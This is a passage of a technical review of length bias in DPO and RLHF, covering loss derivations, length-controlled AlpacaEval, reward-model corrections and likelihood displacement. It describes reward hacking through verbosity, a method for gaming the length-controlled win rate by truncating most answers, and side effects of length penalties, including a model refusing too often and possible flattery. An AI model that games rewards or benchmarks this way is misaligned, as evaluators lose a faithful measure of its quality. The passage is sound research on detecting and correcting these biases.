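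DPO scores an answer by how much its log probability has changed from the reference model's. This change is zero for every answer at the start of training, whatever its length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) leaves out the reference model when it claims that summing the tokens' log probabilities penalizes verbosity because each one is zero or negative.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a different argument. They differentiate the loss with respect to each answer's probability and find that the derivative is larger for the less probable answer, which is usually the longer one. However, this result depends on the choice of variable. With respect to log probability, the derivatives for the preferred and dispreferred answers are

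$$-\beta\,\sigma(-u) \quad\text{and}\quad +\beta\,\sigma(-u)$$

where $u$ is the gap between their implicit rewards. They are equal in size at any length. A longer answer can still affect the weights more, because it contributes more tokens.

The length of the model's own answers depends on when it outputs the token that ends an answer, which none of these arguments establishes. In the earlier example, lowering the chance of ending at each token from 1% to 0.5% adds about 0.005 to the log probability of each continuing token, or 1.5 over 300 extra tokens. A model can therefore reduce its loss on pairs with longer winners by making the end token less likely. It can also reduce the loss by making the winners' wording more likely, which need not change when it stops.

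### Answers unlike those in the data

Park and colleagues looked for the cause in DPO's implicit reward. This reward had little or no correlation with length for answers in the training data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance for answers that the trained model wrote. They conclude that the implicit reward, like a separate reward model, develops a strong length bias on answers that differ from its training data.

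This finding describes how the model changed better than it explains why, because the implicit reward is calculated from the model's own probabilities. We should also expect that reward to correlate somewhat with length. Averaged over the trained model's own choices, each token's log ratio is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative, so longer answers tend to accumulate higher totals. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, measured a divergence of 0.018 per token after applying DPO to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. That adds up to about 3.6 over 200 tokens and 7.2 over 400, even if the model has no preference for length. This reasoning doesn't apply to answers from other writers, because training may have made their tokens less likely.

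The correlation still matters if developers use the implicit reward to choose new training pairs. When *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) tried this, the winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. With a length penalty, they were on average 21 characters shorter.

DPO can favor answers unlike any in its data because the loss leaves their probability largely undetermined. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives a simple example with three possible answers. The data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. If the reference model gives these two the same probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained model also gives them equal probability. It can give them 50% each, or it can give them 1% each and the remaining 98% to the third answer,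 which no one has rated. The example doesn't explain why the favored answers should be long. The slight length bias in the pairs probably shifts probability toward longer answers, but this is an inference.

### Putting a length penalty into DPO

Park and colleagues derived a correction by subtracting $\alpha$ points per token from the reward in the RLHF objective:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha |y|\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

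The penalized reward takes the place of $r$ in the ideal solution. Solving for the raters' reward, as in ordinary DPO, therefore adds a length term:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha |y| + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ cancels as before, leaving the length-regularized loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right)$$

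The new term attributes part of the raters' choice to length, so the model has less of that choice to learn. It is therefore not a bonus for length, though the plus sign may make it look like one. With α at 0.01, a pair starts with a weight of 0.38 instead of 0.50 if the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer, and 0.62 if it is 50 tokens shorter. In the earlier example of a 1% chance of stopping, an α of 0.0005 would cancel the raters' bias exactly and return the average to 100 tokens.

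In Park and colleagues' experiments, the new loss kept answers only slightly longer than the SFT model's. At a given β, it made no statistically significant difference to win rates, with GPT-4 as the judge. But standard DPO needed a β of 0.5 to keep answers short, while the new loss achieved similar lengths with a smaller β, which means stronger optimization. At these similar lengths, the new loss had win rates almost 20% higher on conversations and almost 15% higher on summaries.

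On the conversations, standard DPO nearly doubled the SFT model's answer length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its win rate peaked then, while length and KL divergence kept growing. With the length term in the loss, the win rate rose steadily over two passes and ended higher than standard DPO's. The answers were almost half as long, and the KL divergence was less than 40% of standard DPO's. Park and colleagues suggest that standard DPO quickly learns to write longer answers, which GPT-4 tends to favor, and then fails to learn subtler qualities.

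Later experiments with other models mostly confirm that DPO lengthens answers. Lu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, while Ferrara and colleagues used MultiPref, a set of human ratings. The figures are average tokens per answer.

| Model | Experiment | Before DPO | DPO | With length term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 13B | Lu and colleagues | 262 | 372 | 250 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Lu and colleagues | 421 | 422 | 377 |
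| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Liu and colleagues | 326 | 393 | 318 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | Liu and colleagues | 373 | 437 | 365 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct | Ferrara and colleagues | 289 | 385 | 311 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Ferrara and colleagues | 310 | 378 | 317 |

DPO lengthened answers in all six of Liu and colleagues' settings, two of which appear here. Lu and colleagues attribute the stable answer length of Llama 3 8B Instruct to its extensive earlier training. But the same model wrote longer answers after DPO in Liu and colleagues' experiment, so training settings may matter more than Lu and colleagues suppose.

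The length term affected quality less consistently. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, it improved length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval in four of six settings but lowered scores on MT-Bench, another test of chat models, in five.

The right strength for the length term is also hard to find. Ferrara and colleagues used an α of 0.005, because 0.02 made the smaller model's answers collapse to 138 tokens. Even at 0.005, the implicit reward predicted raters' choices less well when two answers differed greatly in length than when their lengths were similar. They interpret this as a new preference for short answers. By contrast, *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) applied the length term in repeated rounds of DPO, and answers became only 6% shorter.

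### Too much optimization, with or without extra length

Length is only one sign of over-optimization in DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same gap in implicit reward. The experiments used the Reddit summaries, three sizes of Pythia model and seven values of β. Win rates rose and then fell, as described earlier, and most runs with a weak KL penalty peaked within the first quarter of a pass through the data. IPO was less prone to this decline than the other two.

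Adding Park and colleagues' length term did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. At small KL divergences, the model with the length term also won less often than the one without it. DPO must therefore be exploiting something besides length.

Length explained more of the implicit reward in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and more when the KL budget was small. The proposed explanation is that a model with limited capacity, or little freedom to change, relies first on simple features such as length. A small KL budget doesn't necessarily produce the longest answers, because length can account for a larger share of a small change and still grow less in absolute terms.

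Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, also found that these methods get worse as the model moves away from the reference model. They reduced the problem by reweighting the training pairs to account for the reference model's distribution, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

Decoding can also add length. Lamparth and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a DPO-trained model's summaries became far longer when beam search kept more than five candidates. The same happened with PPO, so the effect is not specific to DPO's loss.

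### Separating the data from the loss

In DPO, changing only the preference labels can change the length of the trained model's answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares two ways of labeling the same answers: always preferring the larger model's answer, or asking GPT-4o to judge. Training on GPT-4o's choices produced answers about 200 characters longer, probably because GPT-4o favored longer answers.

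Lu and colleagues came closest to testing the data and the loss together. They made two sets of 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs, one in which the preferred answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They trained Tülu 2 13B on each set, once with standard DPO and once with SamPO, their own loss, which counts the same number of randomly chosen tokens from each answer.

| Training pairs | Average benchmark score, DPO | Average benchmark score, SamPO |
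|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Preferred answer shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |

Changing how the loss counts tokens, while keeping the data fixed, prevented most of the collapse in scores on the second set. The loss clearly matters for training, but these scores measure knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, not output length.

The available length measurements suggest a smaller role for the loss. On the full UltraFeedback data, SamPO reduced the average answer from 372 tokens to 339, which removed only 30% of the increase caused by DPO. On MultiPref, SamPO produced longer answers than DPO, with 421 tokens against 385 for the smaller model and 383 against 378 for the larger. If unequal token counts were the main cause, equalizing them, as SamPO does, should have shortened the answers in both experiments.

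Ferrara and colleagues also compared length with Markdown formatting, another trait that raters liked. An answer at least 1.5 times as long as the other won 73% of the time, and answers with Markdown had almost the same advantage over those without. DPO added 96 tokens to the smaller model's answers but raised its use of Markdown by only 3.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. This contrast could be explained by a loss that is especially sensitive to length. But 59% of the judgments involved a large difference in length and only 26% a difference in Markdown, so the model also had more comparisons from which to learn about length.

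Some developers now average over tokens instead of summing. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, uses averaging because the summed reward gap grows with the number of tokens. But averaging also changes the strength of optimization. The report's β of 5 is equivalent to 0.025 in the ordinary sum for a 200-token answer and 0.0125 for a 400-token one. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) also warns that averaging lowers the effective β, and found that it hurt performance on two benchmarks. A change in answer length after averaging may therefore have more than one cause.

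*AdaDPO* (2026) rebalances DPO's gradients without adding a length term. In 14 of 16 settings, correcting for length helped AdaDPO's win rate more than DPO's, which suggests that AdaDPO relied less on long answers. This evidence is indirect because the corrected win rate still depends somewhat on length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a model whose corrected rate varied from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed.

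Averaging can't remove a bias that is already in the pairs. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, used an averaged loss throughout and still found signs that models were learning superficial features. The problem was worst when all preferred answers came from one model and all dispreferred answers from another. If the first model has a trait in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the second in a share $p_r$, that trait alone predicts the label with accuracy

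$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the first model writes a long answer 80% of the time and the second 40%, you can correctly pick the first model's answer 70% of the time by always choosing the long one and guessing when both or neither are long. More data from the same two models would not change that figure. Curci and colleagues found that drawing answers from more models reduced the problem for most of the models they trained.

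## Which corrections shorten answers without making them worse?

A correction for length should pick the shorter of two answers when that one is better, and leave answers long when the question needs it. Few researchers report whether a correction does both. Most report a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a judge would prefer a model's answers if they were as long as its opponent's.

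### Estimating a win rate at equal length

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, introduced the standard version of this score. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts. For each one, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and outputs the probability that the model's answer is better. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to these probabilities:

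$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

Here $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference. The first term measures the model's overall strength against the baseline, and the last term allows for prompts that are hard for the baseline. The coefficient $\phi$, fitted separately for each model, measures how closely the verdicts follow length. The tanh function limits the effect of very large differences in length.

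The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the length term set to zero. Suppose a model is exactly as strong as the baseline, its answers are one standard deviation longer, and $\phi$ is 0.8. The length term is then 0.61, and the predicted win rate is 65%. Setting that term to zero lowers the prediction to 50%.

The correction brought AlpacaEval's rankings closer to those from human votes on Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between the two rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07). Proprietary models generally moved up the ranking because their answers were shorter. Open models that had been through RLHF fell the most.

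### How to game the corrected score

Dubois and colleagues tested whether a model could still raise its score by writing more. They asked several models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible.

| Model | Ordinary win rate, concise | Ordinary win rate, verbose | Length-controlled, concise | Length-controlled, verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
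| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |

On average, the variation fell from 25% to 10% of the score. The score gap between concise and verbose answers almost vanished for Mixtral, but for the older GPT-4 it only shrank from 13.8 percentage points to 12.2. Some of that gap may be deserved, because a more detailed answer can contain more useful information.

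A more deliberate attack cuts most answers to a few characters and leaves intact only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributes the losses to short length and predicts that the model would do very well at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. Penalizing large values of $\phi$ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2% and hardly affected models whose answers had not been manipulated.

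The formula suggests another weakness. The regression estimates the effect of length from differences among one model's answers, so if the model adds the same amount of text to every answer, the regression may attribute the resulting advantage to the model's strength. The score also doesn't correct for bold type or lists, though Dubois and colleagues point out that the regression could include them. AdapAlpaca, an alternative that Borisov and colleagues describe, avoids the regression by comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length.

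### Taking length out of the reward model

The earliest of the dedicated corrections gives length a reward model of its own. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, train two models together, a main one with 7 billion parameters and a "bias-only" one with 560 million, and fit the product of their scores to the preference pairs:

$$\hat r(x,y) \propto r_{\text{main}}(x,y)\; r_{\text{bias}}(x,y)$$

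The small model has a higher learning rate and random noise added to its input, so it should learn crude patterns such as length while the main model learns meaning. After training, the small model is discarded and PPO is run with the main model alone.

Ordinary PPO made an Alpaca model's answers 34% longer, while PPO with the corrected reward made them 14% longer. Human judges preferred the corrected model's answers 57% of the time, counting ties as half a win, and GPT-4 preferred them 60% of the time. But nothing in the method is specific to length, so the small bias-only model can learn useful patterns too. In a test with 7.1-billion-parameter models, the bias-only model ranked 66.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 67.5% for the main model.

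ODIN, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, names length explicitly. Its reward model has two outputs, $r_Q$ for quality and $r_L$ for length, and their sum has to predict the raters' choices. The core of the loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) + |\rho(r_Q,\ell)| - \rho(r_L,\ell), \qquad r = r_Q + r_L$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The second term pushes the correlation between quality and length towards zero, and the third makes the other output follow length. Only $r_Q$ serves as the reward in later training.

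A correlation of zero rules out only a linear trend. If answers of 50, 100 and 150 tokens score 0, 1 and 0, the correlation is zero, yet the reward clearly favors the medium length. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, use a stricter condition. They sort answers into bins by length and penalize any difference between the distributions of rewards in two bins:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

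Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the averages of many functions of the reward, so it also detects differences that a correlation misses. Wang and colleagues call the results causal rewards, because a reward that length does not influence should have the same distribution in every bin. They acknowledge that equal distributions do not prove that length has no influence.

Their conditional version compares preferred answers only with other preferred answers, and dispreferred answers only with other dispreferred ones. Longer answers can therefore still score higher on average if raters preferred them more often. Both versions had higher win rates than a simple length penalty, but the paper presents the length results only as plots. When the same method was used against a different bias in film reviews, the conditional version lowered accuracy by up to 21 points. Lamparth and colleagues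 warn that a failed training run could explain this drop.

### Fitting the shape of the bias

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, first measure how reward depends on length. They train an ordinary reward model and then a small network $f$ that sees only an answer's length and learns to predict its reward. The two then take turns, eight steps each. The network adjusts $f$ to correlate with the reward as strongly as possible, and the reward model minimizes

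$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) + |\rho(r, f(\ell))|$$

Because $f$ can take any shape, this also penalizes a preference for medium lengths. The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A constant penalty per token can't match such a curve, because a penalty strong enough for short answers is too strong for long ones.

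Zhao and colleagues compared their method with ODIN and a length penalty on Anthropic's HH data. For best-of-N, they drew eight answers, and for DPO, they used each reward model to relabel 8,000 pairs. The win rates are length-controlled and measured against the SFT model.

| Model and reward | Accuracy, longer answer preferred | Accuracy, shorter answer preferred | Best of 8 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
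| Qwen2.5-7B, uncorrected | 80.7% | 56.9% | 148 tokens, 68.3% wins | 254 tokens, 58.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 144 tokens, 69.2% | 227 tokens, 57.7% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 115 tokens, 71.4% | 244 tokens, 58.9% |
| Bias fitting | 73.6% | 65.7% | 125 tokens, 72.6% | 174 tokens, 62.2% |
| Gemma2-9B, uncorrected | 80.9% | 47.6% | 179 tokens, 62.9% | 267 tokens, 57.4% |
| Length penalty | 79.4% | 51.8% | 158 tokens, 62.7% | 250 tokens, 57.8% |
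| ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 168 tokens, 63.5% | 214 tokens, 58.0% |
| Bias fitting | 69.1% | 66.4% | 123 tokens, 66.7% | 189 tokens, 59.5% |

When people preferred the shorter answer, the uncorrected Gemma reward model was less than 50% accurate, and bias fitting raised its accuracy by 19 points. When people preferred the longer answer, bias fitting lowered its accuracy by 12 points. Zhao and colleagues argue that this drop only reflects the model no longer using length as a shortcut, because a model that always chose the longer answer would score 100% on those pairs. The simple average of the two accuracies supports their argument, since it rose from 64.2% to 67.7% for Gemma and from 68.8% to 69.7% for Qwen. But the average doesn't show whether the longer answer was better in some of the pairs that the model got wrong only after the correction.

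Zhao and colleagues examined the answers chosen by best-of-N and found that ODIN mostly moved the choice from long answers to medium ones, while bias fitting also chose more short ones. ODIN's result is what could be expected from a correction for linear trends alone. The comparison is limited because Zhao and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves and give no margins of error.

ODIN has had mixed results elsewhere. In the original experiments, its models beat those trained with an ordinary reward model at the same answer length. In a rerun with OpenLLaMA-3B that Lamparth and colleagues cite, ODIN's length-controlled win rate was 12%, compared with 19% for ordinary PPO and 17% for the SFT model. This run may have failed, since ODIN scored below the SFT model.

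These figures are not directly comparable with Shen and colleagues' win rates, which are against ordinary PPO, or with scores on the public AlpacaEval leaderboard, which use GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline.

### The trend across prompts can mislead

A reward model's scores can rise with length across a dataset even if they don't among answers to the same prompt. Suppose the score rises by one point per 100 words, but only because some prompts get answers that are both longer and better. Subtracting one point per 100 words removes the overall trend, but it also introduces a penalty on the longer of two answers to the same prompt. This penalty affects best-of-N, which compares only answers to the same prompt.

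Lamparth and colleagues found this problem in a 2025 method by Huang, Qiu and colleagues, which estimates the typical reward at each length and subtracts it. Across five reward models tested on AlpacaEval prompts, the average strength of the overall correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But within prompts, the four newest models ended up favoring shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. When each reward model chose the best of 64 answers, length-controlled win rates rose for two of the five and fell for two. Huang and colleagues' DPO experiments had shown gains of 7 to 9.5 points.

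ODIN, causal rewards and bias fitting also measure length across different prompts, so in principle they could have the same problem.

Fein and colleagues instead build their correction from pairs of answers to the same question. They take correct solutions to school mathematics problems, have a model write a longer version of each, and record the reward model's internal activations $h$ for both. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction $p$ that represents verbosity. They then remove it before the reward model computes its score:

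$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

This correction requires no retraining. It made an older reward model favor long answers less strongly, and made newer ones less likely to choose a concise wrong answer over a verbose correct one. Among the corrections here, it has the most direct evidence on both tests, because the mathematics problems have known answers. Accuracy on a general benchmark for reward models hardly changed, at 69.3% compared with 70.1%.

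The effect also appeared in best-of-N selection. With 64 answers per mathematics problem, the average strength of the correlation within prompts fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. On AlpacaEval prompts, with a direction built from new examples, length-controlled win rates improved for four of the five reward models. For the fifth, the corrected choices did worse than the uncorrected ones, winning 46.2% of the time. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model with the corrected rewards.

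### Counting tokens differently in DPO

Corrections to DPO change how the loss adds up an answer's tokens. SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, drops the reference model and uses the average log probability per token:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

The margin $\gamma$ is how far the preferred answer's score should exceed the rejected answer's. Without a reference model there is no KL penalty, so $\beta$ only scales the scores.

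SimPO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, which doesn't grow with length but does depend on how predictable the added text is. Suppose a 100-token answer averages −1 per token and someone adds 100 tokens of stock phrases that average −0.2. The new average is −0.6, so with $\beta$ at 2 the padded version scores 0.8 points higher before any training. Ignoring the margin, the pair has a weight of 0.31 if raters preferred the padded version and 0.69 if they preferred the original. Training therefore initially gives more weight to pairs in which raters rejected predictable padding. If most raters like the padding, training still makes the model more likely to write it.

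Meng and colleagues reported that SimPO achieved length-controlled win rates up to 6.4 points higher than DPO's without making answers much longer. But SimPO changes several things at once, and Lamparth and colleagues note that its results do not isolate the effect of averaging log-probabilities over tokens. Researchers developing a related method, LMPO, could not reproduce SimPO's reported results.

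SamPO, from Lu and colleagues, keeps DPO's reference model and compares equal numbers of tokens. If the two answers have 400 and 200 tokens, it draws 200 at random from the longer one:

$$u = \beta \sum_{t \in S_w} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,t})} - \beta \sum_{t \in S_l} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,t})}, \qquad |S_w| = |S_l| = \min(|y_w|, |y_l|)$$

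The loss is $-\log\sigma(u)$ as before, and each probability is conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens.

LD-DPO, from Liu and colleagues' paper on length desensitization, keeps all the tokens but gives less weight to those beyond the length of the shorter answer. It replaces each log probability, under both the trained model and the reference model, with

$$\log\hat\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t \le m} \log\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \alpha \sum_{t > m} \log\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad m = \min(|y_w|, |y_l|)$$

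Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 leaves out the excess. In the earlier example, where every token's log probability rises by 0.02 and $\beta$ is 0.1, a 400-token answer scores 0.4 points higher than a 200-token one under DPO and 0.2 points higher under LD-DPO with $\alpha$ at 0.5. Under SamPO, the two answers score the same.

In the experiments described earlier, SamPO worked well when every preferred answer was the shorter one, but it did not reliably shorten the model's own answers. Liu and colleagues reported that models trained with LD-DPO gave answers 10% to 40% shorter than models trained with DPO, and scored better on benchmarks.

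LD-DPO's formula has a possible drawback. If raters reject an answer because of three useless paragraphs at the end, LD-DPO gives less weight to the tokens in those paragraphs, so the model learns less from a comparison that should have taught it to stop sooner.

Evidence on Park and colleagues' length term is also less favorable than their headline results. On the Reddit summaries, the term lowered the win rate from about 56% to 45% at a $\beta$ of 0.05. Park and colleagues called such differences statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that this one is significant. They also cite a test with Llama 2 70B in which answers became shorter while length-controlled win rates stayed the same or fell.

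### Why removing a length bias can lower quality

A reward for length can improve answers by accident if longer answers tend to be better. Lamparth and colleagues show this with a simple model. Suppose that the length, confidence and true quality of the reference model's answers follow a joint normal distribution with averages of zero, and that the reward is the sum of all three. Under the RLHF objective, removing length from the reward changes the ideal model's average quality by

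$$-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\text{length},\, \text{quality})}{\beta}$$

When $\beta$ is 1, a covariance of 0.5 lowers quality by 0.5, and a covariance of −0.5 raises it by the same amount. Average confidence changes by the same formula, with confidence in place of quality. The result depends on the covariance in the answers of the model being trained, so testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers can't predict it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same corrected reward model can help one language model and harm another.

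In an experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, a penalty per token made the model more confident and less accurate. The stronger of two penalties shortened answers from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, although the 95% interval from four training runs is wide, at 29% to 52%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed at about 61%, so testing only with those would have missed the decline. The researchers suspect that the penalty discouraged hedging, which reward models already tend to score lower, but they did not test this directly.

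Shortening answers may have other side effects. In a separate rerun of Singhal and colleagues' length penalty, the remaining fault was that the model refused too often. Pressure to be brief could also, in principle, encourage flattery, although sycophancy did not change significantly in Lamparth and colleagues' own training runs. The concern arises from their examination of 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were on average 125 characters shorter than the others.

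A review of 30 published works on correcting biases, most of them about length, found none that met its full standard, which requires better answers and no change in any other unwanted trait. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting. Twelve reported better answers but did not measure enough other traits to rule out a new bias, and thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on quality. The standard is demanding, and a correction that fails to meet it does not necessarily do harm.

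### Keeping length where it is needed

The second test needs prompts that deserve long answers, such as WebGPT's questions. Bu, Huo and colleagues used these questions in 2025 to compare three corrections under PPO. Lamparth and colleagues report that the SFT model's answers averaged 198 tokens and ordinary PPO's averaged 261. GPT-4o compared each corrected model with ordinary PPO, and some comparisons ended in ties.

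| Correction | Average length | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data balanced by length | 125 tokens | 25% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 tokens | 28% | 31% |
| ALBM | 228 tokens | 37% | 28% |

Balancing the data made answers much shorter than before training, and the judge clearly disliked them. ALBM, Bu and colleagues' own method, splits the reward as ODIN does but then adds the length score back with a weight that depends on the prompt:

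$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + w(x)\, r_L(x,y)$$

Longer answers can therefore still earn more reward when a prompt asks for a detailed explanation, but need not when it asks for a date. ALBM's answers were shorter than ordinary PPO's but longer than those of the other two corrections, and only ALBM's won more often than they lost. These results come from a single run and don't separate out prompts that need only a few words.

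Weng and colleagues' bonus for brevity, which barely lowered benchmark scores, works on a similar principle. It applies only among answers that already score well, so a short answer that leaves out something important gains nothing.

Two methods from 2026 change the reward model's training pairs. CDA adds artificial pairs designed to separate length from quality. After PPO, the length-controlled win rate rose from 19% to 37% and answers were shorter. But the test of its reward model included only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, so it could not detect a bias toward short answers. CROME uses a language model to identify what makes an answer good and generates pairs based on those qualities. It raised the length-controlled win rate from 52.4% to 59.9% while making answers only 4% shorter, so the reward model had probably been causing problems other than length before the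 correction.

The most direct way to control an answer's length is to let the user set it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* adds a word limit to the prompts in ordinary preference pairs and swaps the labels if only the preferred answer exceeds the limit. Suppose the preferred answer has 120 words and the other has 60. A limit of 150 words leaves the labels unchanged, while a limit of 80 swaps them. The same two answers thus teach the model that length matters when the prompt sets a limit.

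Models trained this way with DPO kept to word limits far more often than models trained with standard DPO. The method doesn't require anyone to decide in advance whether long answers are good or bad, and it keeps the original preference whenever both answers fit the limit. It helps little with prompts that set no limit, where the length bias of the original pairs remains.

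## Why can DPO make the preferred answer less likely?

DPO can make the preferred answer less likely because its loss depends only on how far that answer's log probability has risen relative to the dispreferred answer's. Suppose training lowers the preferred answer's log probability by 10, making the model about 22,000 times less likely to write it, and lowers the dispreferred answer's by 40. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards differ by 0.1 × (40 − 10) = 3, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05. The loss would be the same if the preferred answer's log probability had risen by 30 and the other's had not changed.

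Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so other answers must gain what the preferred one loses. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that become more likely are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite.

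### How one step can lower both answers

Both answers depend on the same weights, so a change that affects one usually affects the other. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the preferred and dispreferred answers' log probabilities, which are the directions in which to change the weights to raise each one fastest. A small step on the DPO loss moves the weights along $g_w - g_l$. Leaving out a common positive factor, the two log probabilities change by

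$$\Delta_w = \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta_l = g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

The gap between them grows by $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the loss improves. But the preferred answer becomes less likely whenever the overlap $g_w \cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. If $g_w$ is (1, 0) and $g_l$ is (2, 1), the overlap is 2 and $\|g_w\|^2$ is 1. The preferred answer's log-probability falls by 1 and the dispreferred one's falls by 3, so the gap grows by 2.

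Some overlap is normal, because two answers to the same prompt tend to share words and subject matter. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured the overlap for Llama 3 8B after SFT and found it was positive in 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs. In those pairs, pushing down the dispreferred answer would also push down the preferred one. The preferred answer becomes less likely in fewer pairs than that, because its own gradient pushes it up.

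### One prompt and one-word answers

Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to training on many pairs or long answers, or to the SFT stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested whether it could happen without these. In each prompt, they presented a statement and asked whether the model would say it. After a short SFT stage, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, with one token as the preferred answer and another as the dispreferred one. They did this ten times for each pair of tokens, choosing the prompt at random each time, and discarded runs in which the loss ever rose.

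| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", other spellings of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "Yeah", "yes", other spellings of "no" |
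| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other spellings of "sure" |

Displacement can occur without a large dataset, long answers or SFT. When Llama-3-8B was trained without SFT, its probability of "Yes" still fell from 0.94 to 0.10. The probabilities show the largest drop between any two steps of a run, averaged over runs.

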